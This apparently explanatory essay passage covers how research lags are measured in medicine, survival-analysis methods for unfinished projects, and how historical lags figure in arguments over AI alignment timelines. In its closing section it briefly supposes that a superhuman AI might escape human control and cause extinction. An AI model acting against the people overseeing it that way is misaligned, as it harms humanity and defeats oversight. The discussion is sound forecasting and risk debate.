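A rule like this also makes the lag easier to apply to a new project, because people can recognize the event when it happens. In 1971 a reader of Folkman's paper could have seen that he was proposing a new kind of treatment and started measuring the lag from then. Nobody can do this with a "key enabling discovery" if it only becomes clear decades later which discovery was key. A person with a new result today doesn't know whether it is at the beginning of such a history, in the middle, or one of the many results that lead nowhere.

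Measuring from an earlier start event also gives a lower success rate, because projects have more chances to fail. An analyst who applies the success rate and lag of drugs that had reached human trials to a new proposal will overestimate its chance of success and underestimate how long it will take.

### Deciding when research is in use

In drug studies, the end event is mostly easier to choose than the start event, because regulators publish approval dates. But patients may not get a drug as soon as it is approved. The Office of Health Economics notes that one to two years can pass between application and approval. It also cites a study of 11 European countries in which the average further delay before patients had access ranged from 88 to 392 days. These delays often occurred because officials were still negotiating prices. One analysis in the Office's review measures time to a drug's "launch",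 but explains only in an appendix that this means approval.

For treatments other than drugs, the end event can matter as much as the start. Hanney and colleagues give a lag of 26 years from the first evidence linking smoking with ill health to the UK's ban on television advertising of tobacco, and 54 years to the widespread advertising ban. Either ban could reasonably count as the point at which the research affected policy.

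Many studies end at a clinical guideline, because guidelines have dates and list the research behind them. The guideline date makes the lag too long if doctors were already using the treatment, and too short if they ignored the recommendation for years. Morris and colleagues found only one study that ended with actual use in practice. They also mention that doctors widely used lidocaine to prevent complications after heart attacks for 25 years without any evidence that it worked.

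A guideline also needs an organization to write it. The UK government created the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on treatments, in 1999. Olanzapine was already on the market when NICE recommended it in 2002. Hanney and colleagues warn against reading the whole interval as a delay, because NICE had only just begun to publish guidelines. A similar drug developed ten years later could have had a much shorter lag even if the science had taken just as long.

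Even when the end date is always the guideline recommendation, the choice of start date makes a large difference. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* examined 22 new treatments that entered German cancer guidelines between 2022 and 2024. The recommendations came about nine years on average after the start of the first human trial. Those based on a phase III trial came only 1.7 years after that trial was published. The two figures are compatible, but someone could use the first to argue that medicine is slow and the second to argue that guideline writers are fast.

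In *The Long-run Impact of New Medical Ideas on Cancer Survival and Mortality*, Lichtenberg (2018) compared types of cancer in the United States to see how the newness of ideas in research on each type related to later survival. He judged newness by the age of the index terms that librarians had attached to the articles. The share of patients alive five years after diagnosis was strongly related to the newness of ideas in articles from 12 to 24 years earlier.

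Lichtenberg used the whole literature on each cancer, so he didn't select research that had led to a successful treatment. But he tested no gap longer than 24 years, so the upper figure partly reflects that limit. He also measured the gap only up to the year of diagnosis, while his survival figures cover the five years after it. Because he compared whole types of cancer, the result doesn't show how long any one idea took to help patients. It does suggest that lags of a decade or two don't arise only from how analysts choose case histories.

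### What the assumed lag does to estimated returns

Governments use these lag figures when they estimate what medical research is worth. A 2008 report for the UK Evaluation Forum calculated that public and charitable spending on cardiovascular research produced health gains equivalent to a return of 9% a year forever, assuming a lag of 17 years. Morris and colleagues report that the return rises to 13% if the lag is 10 years and falls to 6% if it is 25.

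Simplified arithmetic shows why. Suppose £1 of research eventually produces £4 of better health, all at once. The annual return r is the growth rate that turns £1 into £4 over the lag of L years:

(1 + r)^L = 4

For the same research and the same gain to patients, r is 14.9% with a lag of 10 years, 8.5% with 17 years, and 5.7% with 25 years. In the actual estimate, spending and health gains are spread over many years, so the percentages differ somewhat.

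The 2008 report's final chapter, *Our contribution, our conclusions and main reservations, and a research agenda*, accepts that the returns for both mental health and heart disease are "very sensitive" to the lag. It adds that limited data complicate the relationship by forcing the researchers to use different time periods for different lags.

To calculate the return on research spending, an economist needs a lag that starts with the spending. In the British cancer estimate, that lag is 15 years from funding to practice, whereas the lag from publication to practice is 8 years. If £1 became £4 in 15 years, the annual return would be 9.7%. Using the 8-year lag by mistake would give 18.9%, nearly twice as much. Checking whether the 8-year figure was accurate would not reveal this mistake.

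### Fixed markers on overlapping tracks

Hanney and colleagues proposed a standard set of dated events on several parallel tracks to make lags comparable. They started from a model by Trochim and colleagues, which measures the time between clearly defined markers such as the first study in humans or the approval of a drug. A team can then study a small part of the route without deciding where all the research began.

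Collecting every marker in that model took too much work, and the model gave the impression that research moves in a straight line. Hanney and colleagues therefore kept only 11 markers and arranged them on tracks for discovery research, human research and reviews, public policy, and clinical practice. The tracks can overlap, since laboratory scientists may keep studying a drug after trials have begun, and doctors may use it while researchers are still testing it on new groups of patients.

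They measure each stage from the start of activity on one track to the start of activity on the next. In their case study of screening for abdominal aortic aneurysms, a community study began in 1984 and reported in 1991, but the first large randomized trial began in 1989. They count five years for that stage rather than seven, because adding the full length of each study would count the two years of overlap twice. With their rule, the stages add up to the total, as they do for amlodipine (3 + 1 + 2 + 10 + 7 + 0 = 23 years).

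For amlodipine, 17 years of the 23-year lag came after the first phase III trial began, so a funder would have gained little by speeding up the early trials. For cognitive behavioural therapy for depression, 15 years of the 49-year lag came before human research began, and another 10 passed between the first policy statement and implementation, partly because the health service had too few trained therapists.

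Some of this time is useful. Screening exposes some men to the risks of surgery for an aneurysm that would never have ruptured, so it was important to run a large trial before introducing screening, even though the trial took years. Hanney and colleagues recommend calling the whole interval "time elapsed" and using "time lag" only for undesirable delays, but most researchers use "lag" for both.

The method works best for drugs, which have patents, trial phases and approvals. Psychological treatments often grow out of many small trials with no obvious first one, and the trial phases don't apply to them. For early intervention in schizophrenia, officials issued a policy before anyone had published a review of the research, so the tracks were out of order. Some of the dates are estimates. The team never found a consistent way to divide the discovery track, where they saw the most avoidable delay.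 They measured policy and practice only in the UK, and mostly stopped before any measured gain in health.

The seven case studies also took considerable resources, and Hanney and colleagues say that seven is too few for firm conclusions about policy. They chose the cases partly because they expected to find the information, and all seven were successes. They hoped that software could eventually extract dates from publications, making it practical to study hundreds of interventions.

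Some of the same researchers later considered, in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, why that process might take 17 months rather than 17 years. The comparison is meaningful only if both periods start at comparable events. Counting from the appearance of a new virus leaves out earlier research on making vaccines, while the longer figures for other treatments may include such research. The matrix has a broadly defined discovery track, so an analyst can at least show this earlier research separately.

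A more recent protocol, *Does It Really Take 17 Years for Clinical Trial Results to Reach Clinical Practice?* (2026), instead proposes a narrower measure. The lag starts when the results of a randomized trial first become public and ends when the first clinical recommendation that uses those results is published. Both events leave public records, so two teams that follow the protocol should get nearly the same lag for the same trial. However, the measure leaves out all the research before the trial and everything that doctors do after the recommendation.

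The protocol also includes a variable for marking right-censored trials. In this study it will have the same value for every trial, because the sample includes only trials that have already contributed to a recommendation. The researchers keep the variable so that others can reuse the method, and it would be essential in a study that followed all the randomized trials published in a given year.

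## How can a lag be estimated when most projects have not finished?

Analysts can estimate a lag before all the projects have finished, but they have to include the unfinished projects as well as the successes. Ten invented projects are enough to show how the main methods work.

Three of the ten projects paid off, after 3, 6 and 12 years. The other seven were still open when the analyst last checked them, after 4, 5, 8, 10, 15, 15 and 15 years. The successes took 7 years on average, but that average excludes the open projects. The raw success rate of 30% is calculated by counting them all as failures, even though the analyst followed one of them for only four years.

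### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The Kaplan–Meier estimator avoids both mistakes. At each payoff, the analyst calculates what fraction of the projects still open and under observation paid off. All ten projects were under observation at year 3, and one paid off, so 90% had no payoff yet. By year 6, two others were no longer under observation, which left seven. One of those paid off, and the share without a payoff fell to 90% × 6/7 = 77%. Four were left at year 12, when one more paid off, and the share fell to 77% × 3/4 = 58%.

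| Year of payoff | Projects under observation | Fraction that paid off | Estimated share paid off so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1/10 | 10% |
| 6 | 7 | 1/7 | 23% |
| 12 | 4 | 1/4 | 42% |

The estimate of 42% is higher than the raw 30% because some of the projects that dropped out of view before year 12 would probably have paid off by then. In effect, each project starts with a weight of 10%, and when one drops out of view, its weight is split equally among those still under observation. By year 12, each of the four remaining projects has a weight of 19%.

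The method is named after Kaplan and Meier, whose paper *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958) illustrates it with a durability test. A laboratory tests 100 items for two years and another 1,000 for one year. In the first year, 820 of the 1,100 fail, so 25.5% survive. Half of the 30 survivors in the two-year batch fail in the second year, so the estimated two-year survival rate is 25.5% × 50% = 12.7%. If the laboratory instead dropped the 250 survivors of the one-year batch because their test was incomplete, its estimate would be 15/850 = 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result". Dropping the seven open research projects would be just as absurd, since the estimated share with a payoff by year 12 would be 100%.

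For a cohort of research projects, the Kaplan–Meier curve estimates p × F(t), the chance that a project pays off within t years. The median lag for all ten projects is the time by which half have paid off, which can't be estimated here because the curve never reaches 50%. The analyst also can't extend the curve past year 15, when the last observation ends, so p, the share that eventually pays off, could be anywhere from 42% to 100%. Kaplan and Meier make the same point about a test in which half the items fail on the first day and the rest are still working after 1,000 days. The laboratory should report that 50% survive to 1,000 days, without claiming that they will survive forever.

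Ten projects are also too few for a precise estimate. A standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 85% for the share that had produced a benefit by year 12. In that year, a single project producing a benefit raises the estimate by 19 percentage points.

The estimator also requires projects that drop out of view to have the same prospects as those that stay. Kaplan and Meier say this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny". It is reasonable if observation stops only because the study ends and recent projects are as promising as older ones. But if researchers stop answering questionnaires when their work goes badly, the analyst wrongly treats struggling projects as if they were doing as well as the rest.

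### Abandoned projects

Suppose researchers had abandoned the two projects last checked at 4 and 5 years. If the analyst still records them as open, the estimate stays at 42%, because their weight passes to the projects that continued. But an abandoned project can't pay off, so it should keep its weight and count as one that never paid off.

Statisticians call abandonment a competing risk, meaning an event that prevents the event of interest or changes its probability. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of breast cancer patients at risk of ovarian cancer. A patient who dies can't develop it, and removing a patient's ovaries makes it much less likely.

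To account for a competing risk, an analyst calculates the cumulative incidence, which is the share of projects that have paid off by a given time. The analyst first works out the share of projects still running, counting both payoffs and abandonments as exits. At each payoff, the analyst multiplies that share by the fraction of running projects that paid off and adds the result to the total. The amount added is 70% × 1/7 = 10% at year 6 and 60% × 1/4 = 15% at year 12.

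| Year | Event | Paid off | Abandoned | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Payoff | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 4 | Abandonment | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| 5 | Abandonment | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 6 | Payoff | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 12 | Payoff | 35% | 20% | 45% |

The cumulative incidence by year 12 is therefore 35% rather than 42%. According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, researchers have interpreted figures like the 42% as the probability in an ideal world without the competing events, which here means one where nobody abandons a project. Even then, 42% would be right only if the abandoned projects had been as promising as the others, but researchers usually abandon the ones that look least promising.

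*No cure for cure models* (Putter and Andersen, 2026) shows the effect in data on 1,406 leukemia patients who had bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without relapsing. When those deaths are treated as censored, the Kaplan–Meier estimate of relapse within ten years is 15.3% for patients aged 30 or younger and 13.4% for older ones. The cumulative incidence by the end of follow-up is lower, at 14.0% and 10.9%. (The paper's text gives the last two figures in the opposite order, but the older group's share cannot be above 13.4%.) Older patients died without relapsing at more than twice the rate of younger ones, so fewer of them lived long enough to relapse. A reader who saw only the Kaplan–Meier curves might conclude instead that the transplant cures older patients more often.

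*A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* mentions a rule of thumb that analysts should consider competing risks when the competing event is at least as common as the event of interest. In research, abandonment will often meet that condition because failures usually outnumber successes.

An abandonment is harder to date than a death because researchers seldom announce that they have given up. An analyst can use the end of funding or the closure of a program as the date. If other researchers might revive the work, it is safer to keep checking the project until the study ends and, if there is still no payoff, record it as having none by then.

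### Cure models

The Kaplan–Meier curve and the cumulative incidence both estimate p × F(t), the product of the payoff probability p and the lag distribution F(t). An analyst can fit a mixture cure model to separate the two. Putter and Andersen trace the approach to work by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952.

The analyst chooses a general shape for the lag distribution and writes down how probable each project's record is:

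payoff after t years: p × f(t)

no payoff after t years: 1 − p × F(t)

Here f(t) is the rate at which projects that eventually succeed do so around year t. A computer then searches for the value of p and the lag distribution that together make all the records most probable.

With short follow-up, very different answers can fit the data almost equally well. If none of the ten projects in the earlier example is abandoned, and an eventual success has the same chance of paying off in every year that it remains open, then every project might eventually succeed, with a mean lag of 31 years, or only half might, with a mean lag of 14 years.

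| | Every project succeeds | Half the projects succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Mean lag of successes | 31 years | 14 years |
| Paid off by year 15 | 38% | 33% |
| Paid off by year 50 | 80% | 49% |

The ten records are only about 1.25 times as probable under the first possibility as under the second, so they hardly help us choose between the two. Their predictions for year 15 are close, and follow-up ends before the predictions diverge.

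The analyst therefore needs to follow projects until the payoff curve flattens. If nearly all successes have arrived by then, the height of the flat part is a good estimate of p. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* explains that a flat stretch suggests some cases will never have the event, but it gives the size of that group only if follow-up has been long enough.

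Putter and Andersen argue that even a long flat stretch can mislead. They simulated 5,000 cases in two equal groups, all of which would eventually have the event, and stopped observing each case between time 2 and time 3. The risk rose and fell in waves and was close to zero when observation stopped, so the curves flattened with more than half the cases still free of the event. The data passed formal tests for a plateau and for sufficient follow-up, and a cure model estimated that 56% of one group and 54% of the other would never have the event. When the researchers extended follow-up to between time 6 and time 7, the curves flattened again with about 25% of cases still free of the event, and the data passed the same tests.

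Research payoffs could come in waves, for instance if a new instrument revives many stalled projects at once. A curve can also look flat because nobody has checked for payoffs recently.

Putter and Andersen conclude that cure models should rarely be the first choice in medicine, and that an analysis of competing risks is usually better. This is good advice for research projects too, if the analyst can date the abandonments. Once every project has either succeeded or been abandoned, the share that succeeded is p, and no model is necessary. A cure model is more useful when many projects taper off without a clear end, but its estimate of p is then only as reliable as the reasons for expecting no second wave of successes.

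### Estimating lags from successes alone

Analysts who trace successes backward have no unfinished projects in their data. AIDS researchers had the same problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to know how long people carried the virus before becoming ill. Lui, Lawrence and colleagues (1986) noted in *A model-based approach for estimating the mean incubation period* that the dates of infection and illness were fairly firm for patients infected by a blood transfusion. But nobody knew how many people had caught the virus from transfusions.

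Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times*, describe the general case in which a person comes under observation at the second of two events and the researcher then looks back to date the first. Backward tracing works the same way, so its lags are right-truncated.

Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS*, dealt with this problem by treating the process in reverse time. The analyst works down from the longest lag. For each length, the analyst uses only the successes that started early enough for a lag that long to appear in the data, and calculates what fraction of their lags up to that length were exactly that long.

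In the invented field from the discussion of bias, each year's projects include 40 that eventually succeed, ten each with lags of 5, 15, 25 and 35 years. At the end of year 40, the lags in the list of payoffs average 13.75 years, although the true mean is 20.

| Lag | Latest start that could appear | Successes with this lag | Successes from the same starts with this lag or a shorter one | Fraction |
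|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years | Year 5 | 50 | 200 | 1/4 |
| 25 years | Year 15 | 150 | 450 | 1/3 |
| 15 years | Year 25 | 250 | 500 | 1/2 |

A quarter of successes take 35 years. A third of the remaining three-quarters take 25 years, half of the remaining half take 15, and the last quarter take 5. The analyst has recovered the true distribution, with its mean of 20 years, from a list of successes.

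The calculation compares successes with others from the same starting years, so it doesn't require the number of projects started each year. It works only if the start date of every success is known and the lag distribution has stayed the same over time.

The method can't recover lags too long to appear in the data. Suppose the analyst makes the list at the end of year 30 instead. It contains 250 successes with a 5-year lag, 150 with a 15-year lag and 50 with a 25-year lag. The same calculation assigns one-third of successes to each lag, for a mean of 15 years. The analyst can't tell from the list that a quarter of successes take 35 years.

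The analyst has estimated F(t)/F(τ), where τ (tau) is the longest lag the data could have shown, here 30 years. This is the share of successes arriving within t years among those that arrive within τ years. If the analyst knew from another source that F(30) is 75%, multiplying by 75% would turn each third back into the true 25%. Like any list of successes, this one also contains no information about p.

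Seaman and colleagues applied such methods to 304 people who had died of COVID-19 by a cutoff in early April 2020. They died an average of 7.1 days after their symptoms began. Two had fallen ill 64 days before the cutoff, but most had fallen ill less than 20 days before it, so a delay of 20 days or more could not have appeared in their data. Estimates of the longest delays therefore depended on very few people.

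To estimate the full distribution, the researchers had to assume a mathematical shape for it. With one common shape, the estimated mean was 19 or 36 days, depending on whether they estimated the epidemic's growth rate from the data or used an earlier figure. Across all their models, the estimated share of deaths that take more than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%, compared with 2% in the sample. Two shapes that gave similar results for delays of up to 31 days gave quite different results for longer ones. A good fit to the observed lags is therefore little evidence about lags beyond τ.

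### Pairing successes with failures

An analyst who can't follow a whole cohort can still include some failures. Project SAPPHO, which researchers at the University of Sussex launched in 1968, paired successful innovations with unsuccessful ones. Before starting the project, the team reviewed earlier work and found almost no studies of failed industrial innovations. In *Diffusion of Technical Innovation*, Freeman (1971) also reports a strong "mythologising process" in accounts of successful innovations and inventors.

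Each pair was two attempts to sell similar technology to the same market, one much more successful than the other. The failure might have had some sales, but far too few to justify its cost. The team identified about 50 pairs in the chemical and scientific instrument industries and completed 29. They typically held three to six interviews about each attempt, and questioned customers, consultants and rival engineers to check what the companies told them.

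Only a few of the 201 measures separated successes from failures. Successful innovators understood their users better, paid more attention to marketing, developed the product more efficiently though not necessarily faster, and made better use of outside technology and advice. The people in charge were also more senior. But nearly all the innovators, successful or not, had patents, project teams and organized research. Someone who studied only successes, as Project Hindsight's teams did, could easily have mistaken these shared traits for causes of success.

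The findings are only suggestive. If none of the 201 measures had mattered, about ten would still have differed by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The people interviewed knew how each product had turned out, which could have affected their view of how well the company had understood its users. *SAPPHO updated* (Rothwell, Freeman and colleagues, 1974) confirmed the main results with 43 pairs, but these included the original 29, so the test was not independent.

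Pairing also makes it impossible to estimate p, because half the sample succeeds by design. Robertson (1973), in *Information flow and industrial innovation*, puts the failure rate of new products and processes on the market at 60% to 90%. Suppose the true rate is 80%, and good market research preceded 60% of successes but only 20% of failures. In a paired sample, 75% of the products with good market research would be successes. In a market with 20 successes and 80 failures, 12 successes and 16 failures would have had good market research, a success rate of 43%. That is still well above the 11% for products without it. But predicting a product's chance of success also requires the overall failure rate, which has to come from another source.

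### Sampling from grant registers

A funder's register of grants is better suited to estimating p, because it lists projects when they start, including those that later fail. An analyst can sample projects from it and investigate each in detail. A purely random sample may contain few successes, so analysts sometimes select more of the promising cases, as Project Retrosight did. The results can still represent the whole register if the analyst weights each group by its share of the register.

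Suppose a quick survey of 1,000 old grants finds 100 that seem to have had a high payoff and 900 that seem to have had a low one. The analyst studies 15 from each group and confirms a payoff for 12 of the first 15 and one of the second. The unweighted success rate is 13/30 = 43%. With the correct weights, it is

(100 × 12/15 + 900 × 1/15) / 1,000 = 14%

The single success in the larger group represents 60 of the estimated 140 payoffs, so the estimate is far from precise. Studying more of the apparently unsuccessful grants would improve it, although each one is unlikely to reveal anything interesting. A register also leaves out research that never received a grant, so the success rate applies only to funded projects.

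### The data each method needs

| Method | Data needed | What it can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier | Start dates for a whole cohort, and the date of payoff or last check for each project | p × F(t) up to the longest follow-up, if no projects are abandoned |
| Cumulative incidence | The same, plus the date of each abandonment | p × F(t) up to the longest follow-up |
| Mixture cure model | A whole cohort, followed until nearly all successes have arrived | p and F(t) separately |
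| Reverse-time method | Start and payoff dates for successes, and the study date | F(t)/F(τ) |
| Paired successes and failures | Similar projects with different outcomes | Differences between successes and failures |
| Weighted sample from a register | A full list of grants, the size of each group, and dates and outcomes for the sample | p × F(t) for funded projects |

Backward tracing usually provides only the dates in the fourth row. The first three methods also require records of projects that have not succeeded.

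### When a study of successes is enough

Some questions concern only the conditional lag, the time research takes if it succeeds. A health ministry might ask how long the drugs now in use took to get through each stage of testing, so that it can look for avoidable delays. It can answer that question from a list of successes. To learn how long successful drugs take in general, it would also have to correct for truncation, either with the reverse-time method or by using only drugs that began development so long ago that nearly all those that will succeed already have.

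Anyone judging a new project also needs a success rate from a comparable forward cohort. If the cohort has had τ years of follow-up, its success rate is an estimate of p × F(τ). The analyst can multiply this by the result from the list of successes without knowing p or F(τ) separately:

(p × F(τ)) × (F(t)/F(τ)) = p × F(t)

In the invented field, 7.5% of projects pay off within 30 years, and the corrected list from year 30 shows that a third of those payoffs arrive within ten years. The chance of a payoff within ten years is therefore 7.5% × 1/3 = 2.5%, which matches the true value. Combining these figures is useful when a cohort study recorded how many projects had paid off but not when, or had too few successes to show their timing. It works only for lags of up to τ years, because neither source covers longer lags.

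## How have historical lags been used in arguments about alignment research?

People who argue about whether alignment research will finish in time seldom cite a measured lag. When they give a number of years, it usually comes from one famous case or their own judgment rather than from a cohort or tracing study. More often they appeal to history in general terms, such as by pointing out that philosophy has moved slowly. Several of the best-known arguments don't depend on a historical lag.

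### Half as long as AI itself

The clearest use of a historical lag is in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 *TIME* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The article responded to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI systems smarter than people, wrote that AI had taken more than 60 years to get from the first proposals to its 2023 capabilities. He argued that making superhuman AI safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long".

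The 30-year estimate is half of a 60-year period that has no real end event. The period runs to the day Yudkowsky was writing, so the estimate grows as time passes. Counting from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name, the same rule gives 34 years in 2023 but would have given 24 in 2003. The rule also relies on a single case, includes no failed fields, and has no stated reason for using half rather than a quarter or the whole.

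The start date matters just as much. In its mission and strategy update, MIRI (2024) says it turned to alignment around 2003. Thirty years would end around 2033 if counted from then, or in 2053 if counted from the article. Yudkowsky probably meant the later date, since he was contrasting 30 years with a six-month pause.

Yudkowsky's conclusion about the pause doesn't depend on any of this, because six months would be too short even if the work took five years. He also argues, without relying on a lag, that if the first attempt to control a superhuman AI fails, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, develops this point with an example from astronomy. Astronomers agreed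 by 500 CE that the Sun went around the Earth, and they gave up that belief only after Galileo's telescope produced contrary evidence more than 1,000 years later. The example is about discovering errors, and extra years help alignment researchers only if they can find theirs before a fatal test.

Others use the field's youth as a reason for hope. Woods and Ace, in *Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment*, suggest that a newcomer might be a year away from the crucial insight. Such surprises have happened before. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was 50 years away, but he and his brother flew two years later. His example shows that a pessimistic expert can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show how often this happens, since people remember his forecast only because he succeeded.

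### The record of theoretical research

MIRI used to draw an optimistic lesson from the history of computer chess. *MIRI's Approach* says that MIRI looked for problems researchers couldn't solve even in a much simpler form, such as how to program a computer with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. It compares this work to Claude Shannon's 1950 description of how a computer could in principle play perfect chess, which came 46 years before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

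Those 46 years are a lag with both a start event and an end event, though the dates are debatable. Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in 1996 but lost the match, and didn't win a full match until 1997. MIRI used the figure to show that programmers needed Shannon's concepts before they could write good chess programs, not as a forecast. As a forecast for alignment theory, it would be discouraging, since a theory published today would reach practice in the 2070s.

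MIRI also claimed that people have "a pretty good track record" of building theoretical foundations decades before anyone can apply them. Its examples are Shannon's work on chess, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church's theory of computation, and Andrey Kolmogorov's formal theory of probability. All of these efforts succeeded, and MIRI doesn't count the people who tried to found a theory and failed. It mentions the philosophers and mathematicians who failed for hundreds of years to make probability consistent, but only as Kolmogorov's predecessors.

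MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) describes another success. Philosophers wondered for centuries how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. The article proposes that "Friendly AI" research, an older name for alignment, follows the same path. The lag is centuries if measured from the philosophers but much shorter if measured from Pearl, so the case doesn't show how long alignment will take.

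The article identifies turning philosophy into mathematics as the hard step, because something important can get lost. Some experts believed that Solomonoff induction, a mathematical theory of prediction, had solved the problem of how to learn from experience, but it hadn't. Anyone measuring the lag for that problem could easily have recorded it as solved.

The opening post of a 2013 forum discussion, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, argues from the history of philosophy that a team designing a safe superintelligence probably could not prove its design safe to a high standard. The team would have to settle many philosophical questions, possibly permanently, and the post observes that philosophers have fully solved virtually no significant problem. This argument concerns the payoff probability, p, not how long the successes take.

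One participant replied that the record suffers from a selection effect, because once somebody solves a philosophical problem, it becomes part of a science and people stop calling it philosophy. Galileo and Newton thought of their work as philosophy. This is survivorship bias in reverse, since the solved problems leave the group and make the success rate look too low. The defender of the argument answered that the problems that left philosophy generally had solutions that people could check by proof or experiment, and that the problems in AI safety don't seem to have such solutions. The reply was that nobody can tell in advance which problems will turn out to be easy.

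A forward cohort would help here. A historian could list the questions that people called philosophy in 1700 and record what became of each, whichever university department now teaches it. The result would still matter only if safe AI requires answers to such questions. Another participant doubted that it does, arguing that there are usually many ways to reach a goal and that it would be surprising if all of them required solving the same problem.

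The choice of comparison can also favor practical work. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that nearly all progress in deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, has come from experiments and crude fixes, so progress in aligning those systems will probably come the same way. If that is right, mathematics and philosophy are the wrong fields to use for estimating lags in alignment research. But a history of progress leaves out the experiments that led nowhere, so it is weak evidence of how soon the next success will come.

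*How Hard a Problem is Alignment*, from about 2026, compares progress in alignment with progress on other hard problems after a similar amount of work, rather than a similar number of years. This avoids one weakness of calendar lags, which don't account for a field's size. Ten researchers need 20 years to do the 200 person-years of work that 1,000 researchers can do in about ten weeks. That conversion is valid only if the work can be divided among them.

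### Work that has to be done in sequence

Soares doubts that the most important work can be divided. In 2022 he gave a simplified example in which alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. Different people can work on the four pieces at the same time, but nobody can finish any of them sooner:

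shortest possible time = the longer of (900 / number of researchers, but at least 5 years) and 25 years

Suppose advanced AI is 26 years away, so the research can finish with a year to spare. If some alignment researchers also bring its arrival forward by two years, the research will finish a year too late, even if their work completed all 900 of the divisible person-years. Soares used the example to reject the claim that research is worthwhile whenever it advances alignment more than it advances AI.

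The 25 years are an illustration, not a measurement. Soares supports the figure with his reading of the history of mathematical analysis, quantum physics and other theoretical fields. In his account, one generation works within a slightly wrong framework, and the next learns enough from it to invent a better one. He argues that if alignment needs three such rounds, it can't complete them in five years, however many people join, and he considers even 25 years fast.

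Soares's historical examples all succeeded in the end. This matters less than it would for an estimate of p, because he is arguing about the shortest possible time. Leaving out quick successes would be a more serious problem, since a single theoretical field that went from confusion to a sound theory in five years would show that such speed is possible. Soares doesn't describe searching for such a field.

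Readers objected that his examples came almost entirely from mathematics and theory, and that engineering projects are much easier to divide up, as the rapid technical progress of wartime suggests. Defenders answered that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, since nobody knows even in principle what a solution would involve. Others thought practical techniques without a complete theory might be good enough for the first capable systems, which could then help align their successors.

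Part of the argument holds without historical evidence. If some essential step takes at least 25 years, F(t) is zero for every shorter deadline, and hiring more people won't change that. But the length of that step would have to be estimated from history, and nobody has measured it for alignment.

### MIRI's assessment in 2024

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI called it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It moved its main effort to policy and public communication, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. In December MIRI wrote that progress on alignment had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

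MIRI cites no historical lag in its argument about alignment research. It argues mainly that researchers understand far less about aligning smarter-than-human systems than they would need to. It adds that little progress has occurred, including at MIRI, and that most of the field works on other questions or assumes the central difficulties don't arise. To estimate how much time remains, it reports a fall 2023 poll of most of its researchers. Their median forecast for human-level AI was nine years and the mean was 14.6, and one person forecast 52 years.

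In the notation used for lags, MIRI judges that p × F(t) is very small when t is about nine years. The problem could be too hard to solve at all, or a solution could take decades. A halt that only gave the same research more time would hardly help if p were close to zero, but a halt of several decades could be enough if p were high and the lag long. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should instead use the time to find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter researchers. A lag measured on today's scientists would be weak evidence about that plan.

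An assessment like MIRI's uses knowledge of the particular problem, which an estimate based on lags in medicine would leave out. But it depends on judging how much work remains, and Wright's forecast shows how wrong an expert can be about that. Counting failures in other fields could show how often similar judgments turn out to be right, though it wouldn't directly correct this one.

### Planning for more than one deadline

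In a comment on a 2025 post by Vladimir Nesov, David Manheim complains that people treat the most likely date for AI's arrival as certain, and so undervalue research that would be useful if AI took longer. An agenda that needs 20 years may be worth funding if there is a fair chance that AI is 25 years away, even though it would come too late if AI arrived in five.

Longer timelines also leave time to train researchers and build organizations, so money may achieve more. More governments and companies may also take up the problem, which leaves less for any one person to add. An experienced researcher who can start today may do the most good by preparing for advanced AI to arrive early, while a wealthy funder may do better by preparing for it to arrive later. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* leaves out slow foundational work, the opposite choice from Manheim's. All of these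 judgments depend on how quickly different kinds of research produce results, which the people making them usually estimate from general knowledge.

### Leaving unfinished research to AI

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) defends slow research even for people who are sure that AI will arrive soon. People directing AI systems that do research can choose only among lines of research that somebody has described, so a half-finished theory can be useful as instructions for an AI, even if people alone would have needed decades to complete it. Nesov thinks this applies especially to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how a rational agent should reason and decide. Research on the inner workings of current models is more likely to find uses soon without help from AI.

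Nesov accepts that the human lag may be decades long, but he measures it to the point where humans have a theory clear enough to pass on, rather than a finished technique. A new workforce would then do the rest, and historical lags don't show how fast that workforce would be. They may still apply to steps that consist of waiting. One commenter compared alignment to research on aging, where scientists have to follow people for decades whether or not an AI analyzes the data.

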